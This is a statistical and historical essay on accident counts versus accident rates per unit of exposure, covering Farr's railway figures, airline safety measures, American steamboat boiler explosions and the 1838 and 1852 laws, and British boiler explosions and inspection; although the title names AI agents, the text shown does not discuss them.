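# Accident rates per unit of use as technologies mature: boilers, railways, airlines and AI agents

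## Accident counts, exposure and rates

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened. The number of accidents depends on both how dangerous each use of a technology is and how often people use it. Steam boilers, railways and airliners all went from a few users to many within decades, so their yearly accident counts are a poor guide to whether they were getting safer. British statisticians were calculating accident rates for railway passengers by the 1850s, and aircraft manufacturers now publish them for airliners every year.

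The calculation has three parts. The accident count is the number of accidents in a period, or the number of deaths where a source counts deaths instead. Exposure is the amount of use during which an accident could happen, such as miles travelled, flights, or years that boilers spend in service. The accident rate is the count divided by the exposure in the same period. The National Academies' *Analysis of Risk Measures*, a comparison of the ways American children travel to school, follows this pattern and applies it twice, once with miles as the exposure and once with trips. Turned round, the definition becomes an identity:

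accident count = exposure × accident rate

Published figures can be checked by multiplying the accident rate by exposure. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a 35 percent fall in the accident rate between the last two decades and a 22 percent rise in departures (takeoffs). Multiplying 0.65 by 1.22 gives 0.79, so the number of accidents should have fallen by about 21 percent, which is close to the fall of about 20 percent in Boeing's own count.

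The identity also explains how accidents can increase when flying has become no more dangerous. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) noted that the accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed low but flat for two decades. At a flat rate, the number of accidents grows in proportion to traffic, and the Commission cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, made a similar estimate for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. If flight hours grew as forecast and the rate did not fall, fatal accidents could rise from an average of 380 a year to 484 by 2007.

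### Halving time and doubling time

When both use and safety are changing, it helps to express each change as a time. The doubling time is how long exposure takes to double, and the halving time is how long the accident rate takes to halve. Suppose people use a new machine a million times in its first year, with 100 accidents. Use then doubles every 5 years, and the accident rate halves every 10 years.

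| Year | Uses per year | Accidents per million uses | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 million | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 16 million | 25 | 400 |
| 30 | 64 million | 12.5 | 800 |

If exposure doubles every five years and the accident rate per use halves every ten, the number of accidents doubles every ten years, because exposure grows fourfold in that time while the rate halves. After thirty years there are eight times as many accidents as at the start, even though each use is eight times safer. In general, if exposure doubles every D years and the rate halves every H years, the accident count changes by a factor of 2 to the power (1/D − 1/H) each year. In this example the exponent is 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10, so the count doubles every ten years.

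The count therefore falls only if the rate halves in less time than exposure takes to double. If the two times are equal, the count stays level, however far the rate falls. If the times in the example were swapped, so that use doubled every 10 years and the rate halved every 5, the count would halve every 10 years.

In many rich countries, road deaths rose until about 1970 and then fell. Some researchers thought this peak was inevitable because traffic always rises and the death rate per unit of traffic always falls. Brüde and Elvik (2015) gave a counterexample in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*. If traffic grows by 6 percent a year and the death rate falls by 5 percent a year, deaths rise by about 0.7 percent a year without end (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007), because traffic doubles in 11.9 years while the rate takes 13.5 years to halve.

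A peak in deaths is inevitable if traffic growth keeps slowing while the death rate falls at a steady pace, as Siem Oppe assumed in the models behind the claim. In Norway, however, the pace changed. Deaths per vehicle-kilometre fell by about 2.8 percent a year from 1952 to 1970, a halving time of about 24 years, and yearly deaths rose to 560. After 1970 the rate fell by 5.2 percent a year, a halving time of 13 years, and deaths declined even though traffic grew more than its earlier trend implied. A halving time therefore describes the period it was calculated from, and it can change.

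The same comparison shows how much use can grow before accidents increase. *When may road fatalities start to decrease?* describes an analysis of ten European countries by Lassarre (2001), who estimated that road safety improved by an average of 6 percent a year and concluded that traffic on European roads could grow by 6 percent a year without more deaths.

### The choice of unit

An accident rate depends on whether exposure is measured in journeys, miles, hours or machines. William Farr (1807–1883), the statistician who set up the routine recording of causes of death in England, worked through an early example. His *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England* for 1868 discussed a popular saying that no place was safer than a first-class railway carriage.

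The railway companies had reported 105 passenger deaths in the three years 1866 to 1868, or 35 a year. In 1867 passengers made 250,598,982 journeys, besides those of 84,418 season-ticket holders. After an allowance for the season tickets, Farr put the chance of death at 0.00000012 per journey, or about one in 8.3 million. (Crediting each holder with 600 journeys a year, a number Farr uses elsewhere in the letter, gives the same figure.)

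Much of the apparent safety of rail travel came from the shortness of the trips. The risk of dying in a railway accident was one in 8.3 million per journey, but the average journey covered only 9.6 miles and took perhaps half an hour. To compare this risk with annual death rates from other causes, Farr multiplied it by 17,520, the number of half-hours in a year. He found that railway accidents would kill about 2 in every 1,000 people a year if they travelled by train without stopping. Ordinary mortality at the age of thirty was 10 per 1,000, so constant travel would have raised it by a fifth.

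A season-ticket holder who spent an hour a day on the railway for 300 days added less than one in 10,000 to the year's risk, which Farr considered too little for anyone to take into account. The carriage was no "harbour of perfect safety", but the commuter had little to fear because he spent so little of the year in it.

The death counts used in the calculation are uncertain. For 1868, railway companies reported 150 railway deaths of all kinds in England and Wales to the Board of Trade, the government department that collected their returns, while death registrations recorded 797. Julian Champkin, retelling the story for the Royal Statistical Society (2013), accuses the companies of fudging the figures. Farr explained the gap more mildly, saying that the law did not require many companies to report workers' deaths and that probably none reported people who died weeks after an injury. Since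 workers made up most of the missing deaths, the passenger rate is probably more accurate than the totals suggest, though Farr thought it was still too low.

Changing the unit also changes how large an improvement looks. The risk per journey was about nine times lower by the late 1860s than in 1840–3, when one passenger died for every 944,550 journeys. But the average journey had shortened from 18 miles to under 10, so the risk per mile was only about five times lower, which is the figure Farr gave. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between countries. *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reprints a 1903 article by Holt Schooling in which the chance of death or injury on American railways was close to eight times the British one. Schooling conceded that American journeys lasted longer, which left more time for something to go wrong on each.

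The best unit of exposure depends on where the danger lies. For airlines, departures are a better unit than miles because the danger is mostly near the ground. Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 show that landing takes up 1 percent of a typical 1.5-hour flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57 percent of the flight and accounts for 10 percent. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) found the same pattern in 15 fatal accidents to scheduled US domestic jets between 1987 and 2006. Only one of the emergencies began at cruising altitude, and the flights were on average slightly shorter than usual. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops at Toronto and Calgary is therefore roughly three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is practically identical. A rate per mile would hide that difference and make an airline look safer merely for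 flying longer routes.

Miles are a suitable measure of exposure when danger grows with distance. Each extra mile by road or railway brings more junctions and more chances of meeting another vehicle, so a traveller who goes twice as far runs roughly twice the risk. The usual unit for railways is the passenger-mile, one passenger carried one mile. It is an imperfect fit because passengers also face risks in getting on and off, which they do once per journey, however long it is. Of Farr's 35 deaths a year, the companies blamed 12 on the passengers' own misconduct or want of caution. In one such death described in the letter, a solicitor fell under the wheels while trying to get out as the train started.

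The natural unit of exposure for a factory boiler is the boiler-year, which is one installed boiler in service for one year. Distance does not apply because the boiler stays in place, and dangers such as corroded plates or a neglected safety valve depend on the boiler's age and how well its owner maintains it. The boiler-year does not measure how heavily a boiler is used, so one fired day and night counts the same as one fired for a few hours a week.

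The choice of measure matters because common measures of airline safety don't closely track a passenger's risk of death. Barnett compared eight of them, for US airlines over the same twenty years, with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. The highest correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the two measures that included nonfatal accidents had slightly negative correlations. Some of the disagreement comes from the numerator, because a count of fatal accidents gives the same weight to a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 as to a crash that kills them all.

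### Small counts

Some of it is also likely to be chance, since 15 fatal accidents in twenty years is less than one a year. If accidents happen independently of one another, the count in a given year typically differs from its long-run average by about the square root of that average. The count typically varies by about 10, or a tenth, when the average is 100 a year, but by about 2, or half, when the average is 4. With a constant average of 4, about one year in eleven would have no more than one accident, and about one in twenty would have eight or more. A newspaper could report such years as a breakthrough or a crisis even though the average had not changed.

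Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts four fatal airline accidents in 2024 and three in 2025. That difference of one accident lowered the rate by a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.09 per million flights. The 2025 count leaves out a Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise the 2025 rate to 0.11 and eliminate most of the improvement.

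Death counts fluctuate more than accident counts, because a single accident can kill many people. Farr used figures of 24 passenger deaths in 1866, 28 in 1867 and 53 in 1868, when 33 people suffocated or burned in a railway disaster at Abergele in Wales. Comparing only 1866 and 1868 would make the danger seem to have doubled.

The remedy is to add up the accidents of several years and divide by the exposure of the same years. Farr pooled three years of deaths. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives five-year averages alongside its annual figures and notes that even one accident among nearly 40 million flights a year affects the global data. Airbus uses a ten-year moving average. At 4 accidents a year, ten years give 40 accidents, with a typical random variation of about 6, so the uncertainty falls from half the count to about a sixth.

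Pooling data over several years makes the figure lag behind events. If the accident rate halves every ten years and use is steady, the average over the past ten years is about 44 percent above the current rate. The pooled figure would also be slow to show a sudden rise in the accident rate.

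## Steamboat boiler explosions on American rivers, 1825 to 1860

Before the Civil War, steamboats carried much of the passenger traffic on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other rivers of the American interior, and their boilers sometimes exploded. In 1838 and 1852, Congress passed laws to prevent these explosions. The 1838 law was the first federal safety regulation in the United States. Historians have long had counts of the explosions, but for most of the twentieth century they had no figures for exposure, such as mileage and passenger numbers. In his 1949 history of steamboats on the western rivers, Louis C. Hunter regretted that nobody could compare the danger with that of modern transport without these figures.

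*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft working paper, combines accident counts with a measure of steamboat use. The counts come from Denault's 1993 doctoral dissertation. Earlier historians had relied on newspapers and government reports, which Denault corrected and supplemented from steamboat directories, notably a list of American merchant steam vessels lost between 1790 and 1868. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives his national total for roughly 1818 to 1848 as 2,221 deaths, compared with 2,563 in an older tally by a steamboat captain. About 79 percent of the deaths Denault counted, or 1,755, occurred on the western rivers. The yearly series for 1825 to 1848 adds up to 1,724, which is close to that figure.

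The exposure figures are based on the work of the economic historians Erik Haites, James Mak and Gary Walton, who estimated the tonnage of the western fleet and the miles its passengers and crews travelled. Denault updated their estimates using a newer edition of the list of lost vessels. The figures are in person-miles, which count crew as well as passengers. They are reconstructions with no stated margin of error.

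### The calculation

Langlois and colleagues give a rate for each year, and multiplying it by that year's person-miles gives the number of explosions. In 1825, for example, passengers and crews travelled 50.3 million miles and there were 0.07952 explosions per million, which makes 4 explosions. Every year except 1830 gives a whole number, a good sign that the rates and mileages match. Because most years had fewer than a dozen explosions, the table below combines years in groups of five. The three middle rows cover the five years up to the 1838 law, the five years after it, and the last five full years before the 1852 law.

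| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions per year per 100,000 tons of boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 | 19 |
| 1834–38 | 2,324 | 53 | 634 | 23 | 273 | 18 |
| 1839–43 | 3,882 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 1847–51 | 7,812 | 68 | 817 | 8.7 | 105 | 10 |
| 1856–60 | 13,706 | 25 | 402 | 1.8 | 29 | 2.5 |

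Between the first and last periods, exposure grew about 31-fold and the explosion rate per person-mile fell about 21-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are 31 years apart, so the rate halved about every 7.1 years while exposure doubled about every 6.3 years. Because exposure grew slightly faster than the rate fell, the number of explosions rose from 17 to 25. These counts are small enough that, allowing for chance, the fall in the rate could have been anywhere from 11-fold to 38-fold, which corresponds to a halving time of six to nine years.

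The death rate fell much less, by a factor of about 7, because the average number of people killed per explosion rose from 5 in the late 1820s to 16 in the late 1850s. According to Bernhardt, Denault attributes this rise to larger boats that carried more people per ton. Total deaths more than quadrupled, although the number of explosions rose by only half.

Fuller boats also distort the explosion rate. If a boat carries three times as many people, its person-miles triple and its explosions per person-mile fall by two-thirds, even if its boilers are just as dangerous. Measuring explosions per boiler-year would avoid this problem, but nobody has counted the boilers on the western rivers. The nearest substitute in the series is the tonnage of the fleet, which grew only about 11-fold between the two periods. Explosions per ton fell about 8-fold, much less than the 21-fold fall per person-mile.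 But explosions per ton understate the improvement, because boats became faster and ran on more days of the year, so each ton of steamboat travelled farther in 1860 than in 1825. The improvement in the boilers themselves was probably between 8-fold and 21-fold.

The 1830 figures contain a mistake. The passenger and crew mileages for that year are identical to those for 1828, although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter. Multiplying their total, 101.5 million person-miles, by the 1830 rates gives 10.2 explosions and 116.8 deaths. A total of 99.1 million would give whole numbers, 10 and 114, so the rates were probably calculated from a different total than the one printed. Even 99.1 million looks too low, since the total was 125 million in 1829 and 179 million in 1831. With about 150 million person-miles, the 1830 explosion rate would be a third lower and no longer the highest in the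 series. The table therefore omits 1830.

### Why the boilers exploded

A typical western steamboat had up to seven boilers side by side. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues, tubes that carried hot gases from the fire, ran through the water inside. The water cooled the flues, but if it fell too low to cover them, the exposed metal overheated and weakened until the steam pressure could burst it.

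Bernhardt puts the usual depth of water above a steamboat boiler's flues at only one inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The pumps that refilled the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going at landings to save time, and the water boiled away without being replaced. For this reason, most explosions happened at or near docks.

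Steamboat engineers knew that low water in the boiler was linked to explosions, but they didn't know why. Many had served apprenticeships as short as three months. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, experimented on boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry.

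The experiments disproved two popular theories. One was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Bache's team showed that the water did not break down. The other was that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. In the experiments, injecting water lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. The team also found that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure, which drew attention to the strength of the metal. They criticised the taps then used to check the water level and made recommendations on the quality of iron.

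Few people on the rivers read the report, which had a print run of 500 copies and also appeared in instalments in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted it at length. Better equipment spread at about the same time. Glass tubes that showed the water level became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced weaker cast iron in the ends of boilers. The most important device was probably the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked.

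### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The first law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), passed the House after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April of that year and killed 151 people. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each inspector $5 per visit. Crews had to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

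The Act's weakness was its inspections. It told inspectors to make a "thorough examination" and say whether the boilers were sound, but it prescribed no test and set no limit on pressure. Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent, which is unsurprising because inspectors were paid only by the owners whose boats they examined. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking, since a boiler can appear sound and still be too weak for its working pressure. The Act also required "experienced and skilful engineers" but created no licence to identify them. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

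The Act of 30 August 1852 replaced opinion with a hydrostatic test, which every boiler on a passenger steamer had to pass before use and once a year afterwards. Inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it to a set pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. For the high-pressure boilers usual on western boats, the test pressure was one and a half times the permitted working pressure. A new boiler of standard size and thickness could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it was tested at 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by their strength relative to that standard.

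The Act also required boats to have a supply of feed water that worked whether or not they were moving, and to keep at least four inches of water above the flues. Makers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Engineers and pilots had to satisfy inspectors of their character, knowledge and experience to get a one-year licence, which the inspectors could revoke. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve risked a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

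Inspectors now drew a government salary. The Act still charged owners $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspection from them. The fee went to the customs collector, so an inspector earned the same whether he passed a boat or failed it. Ferries, tugs and small canal steamers were exempt. The provisions on inspectors and licences took effect at once, and the rest took effect on the main western rivers on 1 January 1853.

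### Estimating the effect of the laws

The number of explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, and deaths fell from 238 to 10, while person-miles rose by 13 percent. An advocate of the new law wrote a letter in 1853 that Scientific American printed as *The New Steamboat Law*. He believed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since January, compared with more than 500 people killed in the same months of 1852. Explosions rose to 10 and deaths to 114 in 1854, but the rate never returned to its old level.

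To separate the law's effect from the longer trend, Langlois and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the yearly explosion rate on time, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people per boat, and an indicator for the years from 1853 onward. With age and load held constant, the explosion rate fell by about 16 percent a year, and from 1853 it was a further 65 percent below the level the other variables implied. The corresponding drop in the death rate was 83 percent. Both drops were statistically significant at the 1 percent level, and a second model, designed for count data, also showed a significant reduction.

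The paper also tests other starting years for the marker. Starting it in 1848 or 1850 produces no significant effect, while starting it in 1854 or 1856 produces a weaker effect than the true date does. Another test checks whether the whole relationship between the variables changed. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.31 for this, but that is an arithmetical error, since the figures beside it give about 3.9. The result is significant either way, because the threshold is 2.71.

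A regression marker for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and the paper omits the model that included it. The raw figures are more favourable to the law. Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839, and the pooled rate more than halved between 1834–38 and 1839–43, a change too large to put down to chance. In a regression with a steady downward trend, the trend can account for a drop of this kind, especially when the rate had also fallen steeply in the late 1820s. Better engines could also explain the drop, because Hunter dates the mature form of the western steamboat engine to the end of the 1830s. They may be the likelier cause, given how poor the inspections were, but the statistics do not rule out some effect of the law.

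Langlois and colleagues used relationships estimated from earlier years to project explosion rates without the 1852 law. Multiplied by the person-miles travelled, their projected rates come to about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap was widest in 1853, with 22 explosions expected and 5 observed, and had narrowed to 10 and 6 by 1860. On this projection, much of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come anyway.

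The narrowing depends on assuming that the explosion rate would have kept falling quickly, but the raw rate had hardly changed in the decade before the law, from 10 per billion person-miles in 1839–43 to 8.7 in 1847–51. If it had stayed at 8.7, there would have been about 181 explosions in those eight years. The projected rates fall faster because the regression combines a strong downward trend over time with an offsetting upward effect from heavier loads. Time and load rose together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the estimated effect of load even changes sign between the periods before and after the law.

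The table of projections also lists actual rates, some of which differ from those in the main series. For 1854, the table gives 0.00476 explosions per million person-miles, compared with 0.00429 in the main series. The main series is probably right, because its rate corresponds to 10 explosions that year, while the table's rate corresponds to 11.1, which is not a whole number. The discrepancies are too small to affect the result.

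It is harder to say which part of the law worked. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test. But Bernhardt found in archival research that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. A boiler tested at 165 and run at 175 had no safety margin, although the test would still have removed the weakest boilers from service. The Evans safety guard, a required device that used an easily melted alloy to warn of overheating, seems to have contributed little. The Treasury had fitted hundreds of boats with it by 1855, but Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well, and engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

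The doctor pump, the glass gauge and wrought-iron boiler ends all spread in the years just before 1852, which also makes it harder to credit the law with the fall in explosions. But this equipment should have lowered the rate gradually as owners adopted it, and there were as many explosions in 1852 as in 1850. A fall of two-thirds in the first year of enforcement fits the law better, perhaps because it compelled the remaining owners to adopt equipment that the more careful ones already had.

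### Safety before regulation

The working paper's title is a response to a well-known article by the historian John G. Burke, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). Burke wrote that the country trusted steamboat owners' self-interest to protect the public until a rising death toll and the efforts of scientists and engineers forced it to accept federal regulation. In *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a legal history of the period, Mashaw (2008) agrees that the steamboat laws created the first federal agency to supervise a private industry in detail, but he finds little evidence for Burke's claim that Congress first had to overcome serious constitutional doubts.

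Langlois and colleagues dispute that the unregulated system was failing. They argue that boiler safety per person-mile had improved steadily from the beginning, and that the 1852 law only accelerated the process. They credit gradual improvements by boilermakers and mechanics, as well as a change in ownership. Sole owners, they argue, had more reason to supervise their crews than one partner among many, and held a larger share of boats in 1860 than in 1830. But that share fell slightly between 1830 and 1840, while the share owned by groups of five or more rose, so ownership cannot explain the early gains.

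Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between counts and rates. Yearly deaths from explosions on the western rivers rose from about 18 in the late 1820s to about 163 in 1847–51, the increase that alarmed the public and that Burke described. Langlois and colleagues emphasise that the explosion rate per person-mile fell more than 4-fold over the same period. Both accounts are correct because exposure grew 17-fold.

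Their case is much weaker on the other measures. A traveller's risk of dying in an explosion, per mile, was higher in 1834–38 than in the late 1820s, and would have been slightly higher even without the *Moselle*. By 1847–51, 22 years after the first period, it had fallen to a little over half its original level. Explosions per ton also roughly halved over those 22 years, but nearly all of the fall came after 1838, when the boats were no longer strictly unregulated. Then, in the nine years between the midpoints of the last two periods, the death rate fell 3.6-fold and explosions per ton fell 4-fold. Boilers became safer before effective regulation, but the claim of steady improvement rests largely on a unit that makes boilers look safer when boats are fuller.

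Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have improved safety more than its rules did. *Not Originally Intended*, a critical review of Mashaw's work in the Claremont Review of Books, similarly argues that owners had every reason to prevent explosions but did not know how. The yearly figures offer little direct support for this. The Patent Office circulated the Franklin Institute's findings in 1849. There were 10 explosions that year, then 16, 10 and 16 in the next three. The research may still have improved safety by shaping the law, whose rules on feed water and iron plates dealt with dangers that Bache's team had studied.

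### Accidents outside the series

The series ends in 1860, five years before the *Sultana* disaster, and counts only boiler explosions, not collisions, fires or snags (submerged trees that tore open hulls). Langlois and colleagues note that the danger from explosions was of the same order as that of car travel for most of the twentieth century. The rate of 29 deaths per billion person-miles in 1856–60 is close to the American figure of 26 per billion vehicle-miles for cars in 1987. But this comparison makes steamboats look safer relative to cars than they were, because the car figure includes every kind of fatal crash and cars often carry more than one person per vehicle-mile.

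Counts of boiler explosions can leave out most of the steamboat deaths in a given year. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* listed 474 deaths on steamboats in the United States, using figures from a government inspector. Explosions and a burst boiler at Baton Rouge killed 125 people, and fires killed 41. Collisions killed 308, of whom 300 died when the *Lady Elgin* sank on Lake Michigan. The magazine blamed the collisions on sailing vessels that carried no lights.

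## Explosions per installed boiler in factories and mills

Most steam boilers were on land, in mills, collieries, ironworks and hotel basements. In nineteenth-century Britain, engineers and insurers kept fairly good lists of explosions, but nobody counted the boilers. Estimates of their number around 1870 ranged from 100,000 to 200,000, so the explosion rate per boiler-year could have halved without anyone being able to detect it.

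### British explosions, 1800 to 1885

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely exploded because they seldom worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch. From the early 1800s, Richard Trevithick and other engineers used pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines more economical but put much more strain on the boiler. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reprints the explosion counts that a parliamentary committee published in 1870. The last row of the table gives the total of his yearly figures for 1878 to 1885, which come from a history of the Vulcan boiler insurance company.

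| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 24.8 | 48.6 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 48.3 | 71.0 |
| 1878–85 | 326 | 329 | 40.8 | 41.1 |

The early counts are almost certainly far too low. Until the 1880s, only coroners officially investigated explosions on land, and they could act only if someone had died. Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, spent years collecting records from inquests, newspapers and inspectors. His *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) lists 1,046 explosions up to 1866, including those on ships and locomotives. He thought no type had exploded more often than the "haystack" boiler, a squat iron dome up to 20 feet across. But his list omits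 most haystack explosions, because these boilers generally stood alone at collieries and seldom did enough damage to attract attention.

Between the 1840s and the 1860s, recorded boiler explosions rose 4.6-fold and deaths from them rose 3.4-fold. Explosions may have become less deadly, but some of the difference probably comes from engineers recording more of the small explosions that killed nobody. Deaths are therefore a more reliable guide to the trend than recorded explosions.

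The causes of the explosions are less certain than their number. Marten could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions he counted, and he suspected that many of the explanations for the others were wrong. Inquest juries seldom understood boilers. In 1866, thirty years after the Franklin Institute's experiments, a jury in Leicester still blamed an explosion on steam that had broken down into explosive gases. Marten thought a manhole had weakened the boiler's shell.

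Bartrip compares the deaths with the horsepower of stationary steam engines, the closest measure of exposure that covers the whole period. From about 1840 to 1869, deaths grew faster than horsepower, so deaths per horsepower rose. He adds that the horsepower figures may be too high for the early years and that correcting them would strengthen his finding. It would actually weaken the finding, because horsepower would have grown faster from a lower starting level and deaths per horsepower would have risen by less. More complete recording of deaths would also account for some of the rise. But if boilers were getting larger, their number grew more slowly than horsepower, and deaths per boiler rose by more than deaths per horsepower.

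Deaths from boiler explosions fell after about 1870, while horsepower kept rising. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected its members' boilers and also collected national figures, counted 390 deaths from 1863 to 1868, compared with 244 railway passengers killed in the same years. Its founder, the engineer William Fairbairn, put the deaths for 1863 at 76, which leaves 314 for 1864–68, or about 63 a year. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users' Association Registers of Explosions* gives 617 deaths between 1864 and 1874. If that total includes both end years, 303 people died in 1869–74, or about 50 a year. The average for 1878–85 was 41 a year.

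Politicians were slow to notice the improvement. In February 1882, Hugh Mason, a mill owner and president of the Manchester association, argued for a new law in the House of Commons. He described an average of one explosion a week and one death every four days, which is 52 explosions and 91 deaths a year. In 1881 there were 36 explosions and 40 deaths.

### The number of boilers

In June 1895 an MP for Salford asked James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, to consider making boiler inspection compulsory. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Bryce replied that he did not know for certain how many boilers there were. If there were between 150,000 and 200,000, he said, about one in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. On his figures, stronger materials and better workmanship had not reduced the rate of explosions.

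His rate implies 75 to 100 explosions a year, roughly twice the average for 1878–85. The Board of Trade was probably counting more kinds of accident, though explosions may have doubled in a decade. The Irish Statute Book's *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* required the owner or user of a boiler to report any explosion to the Board within 24 hours, even if nobody was hurt, or risk a fine of up to £20. The Act defined a boiler broadly, as any closed vessel that generated steam or heated a liquid, or any vessel that received steam for heating or boiling. A burst steam-heated pulp digester in a paper mill therefore counted as a boiler explosion, although few people would have included the digester in an estimate of the number of boilers.

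The 1882 Act exempted domestic boilers, boilers in government service, certified steamships, and explosions that fell under the mining laws. An 1890 Act extended the law to ships and mines, so Bryce's 1895 figure could include explosions at sea and underground that no earlier count of factory boilers would have covered. Bartrip writes that the 1890 Act also covered domestic and government boilers, but the amended text still exempts both.

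The yearly figures behind the last row of the table hardly changed when reporting became compulsory, averaging 37 explosions in 1880–82 and 39 in 1883–85. This suggests that whoever compiled them kept to an older, narrower definition, so they are a better match for the 1860s than Bryce's figure. Bartrip warns that the committee's figures and the insurer's sometimes differ for years that both cover, though the differences do not affect the trend.

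With so uncertain a number of boilers, it helps to calculate the rate for several possible numbers.

| Explosions per year | If 100,000 boilers | If 150,000 boilers | If 200,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.3 (1860–69) | 1 in 2,070 | 1 in 3,110 | 1 in 4,140 |
| 40.8 (1878–85) | 1 in 2,450 | 1 in 3,680 | 1 in 4,910 |

Bryce's rate of one in 2,000 for 1871 fits the number of explosions in the 1860s only if Britain then had about 100,000 boilers, the lowest estimate. If it had 200,000, the rate was about one in 4,000, and his figure for 1895 would mean that boilers had become twice as likely to explode. His claim that the rate had not changed also assumes that the definition of an explosion stayed the same, but Parliament had changed it twice.

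The explosion rate fell between the 1860s and the early 1880s for every boiler count in the estimated range, because the change in the rate depends on how much the number of boilers grew, not on the starting number. Even if the number did not grow, explosions per boiler fell by 16 percent and deaths per boiler by 42 percent. For the explosion rate to have stayed level, about a sixth of Britain's boilers would have had to disappear while steam power was expanding quickly. The fall in explosions is slightly larger than chance would easily produce, and the fall in deaths is much larger.

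The speed of the improvement depends on how much the number of boilers grew between the two periods, whose midpoints are 17 years apart. If the number did not grow, the explosion rate had a halving time of nearly 70 years. If it doubled, the halving time was about 14 years, still twice as long as for steamboat boilers before the Civil War. The British records do not show which figure is closer.

Other countries counted their boilers. Officials in the German states registered the boilers that existed at the start of 1879, and the empire's statisticians published figures on explosions for every year from 1877. Those figures are scattered through many volumes, but dividing explosions by registered boilers would give a rate without having to estimate the number of boilers. *Die Dampfkessel im Deutschen Reich*, a table of boilers in Germany on 1 January 1934, lists 79,875 stationary boilers by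 design and size. Of these, 43,024 had large internal flues and 11,966 were water-tube boilers, in which water ran through tubes surrounded by hot gas. France published an annual bulletin of accidents with steam equipment from 1881.

In 1902, Britain was still estimating how many boilers were in use. When the Commons ordered a table of boiler accidents on land that year, at the request of Lord Charles Beresford, the blank form printed in Hansard had a column for the "estimated number of boilers in use".

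### Inspection and insurance

British boiler owners began paying for private inspections in 1855. Fairbairn had called for regular inspection at an inquest in 1851, and he spent 1854 persuading manufacturers around Manchester to pay for it themselves. He invited 635 firms to join an association, and 271 did. Each paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler. In return, an inspector regularly examined the boilers and wrote a report, though he could only advise the owners. Fairbairn said openly that the scheme was meant partly to remove any pretext for government inspection.

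The association at first refused to insure the boilers it inspected, arguing that insurance would make owners careless. But many owners wanted cover, and in 1859 a rival company in Manchester began to sell inspection and insurance together. The association lost business, and in 1864 it began promising to pay if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some owners took out a policy for a nominal sum, such as £100, just to get a cheap inspection. Because the insurer had so little money at risk, it sometimes did not inspect these boilers.

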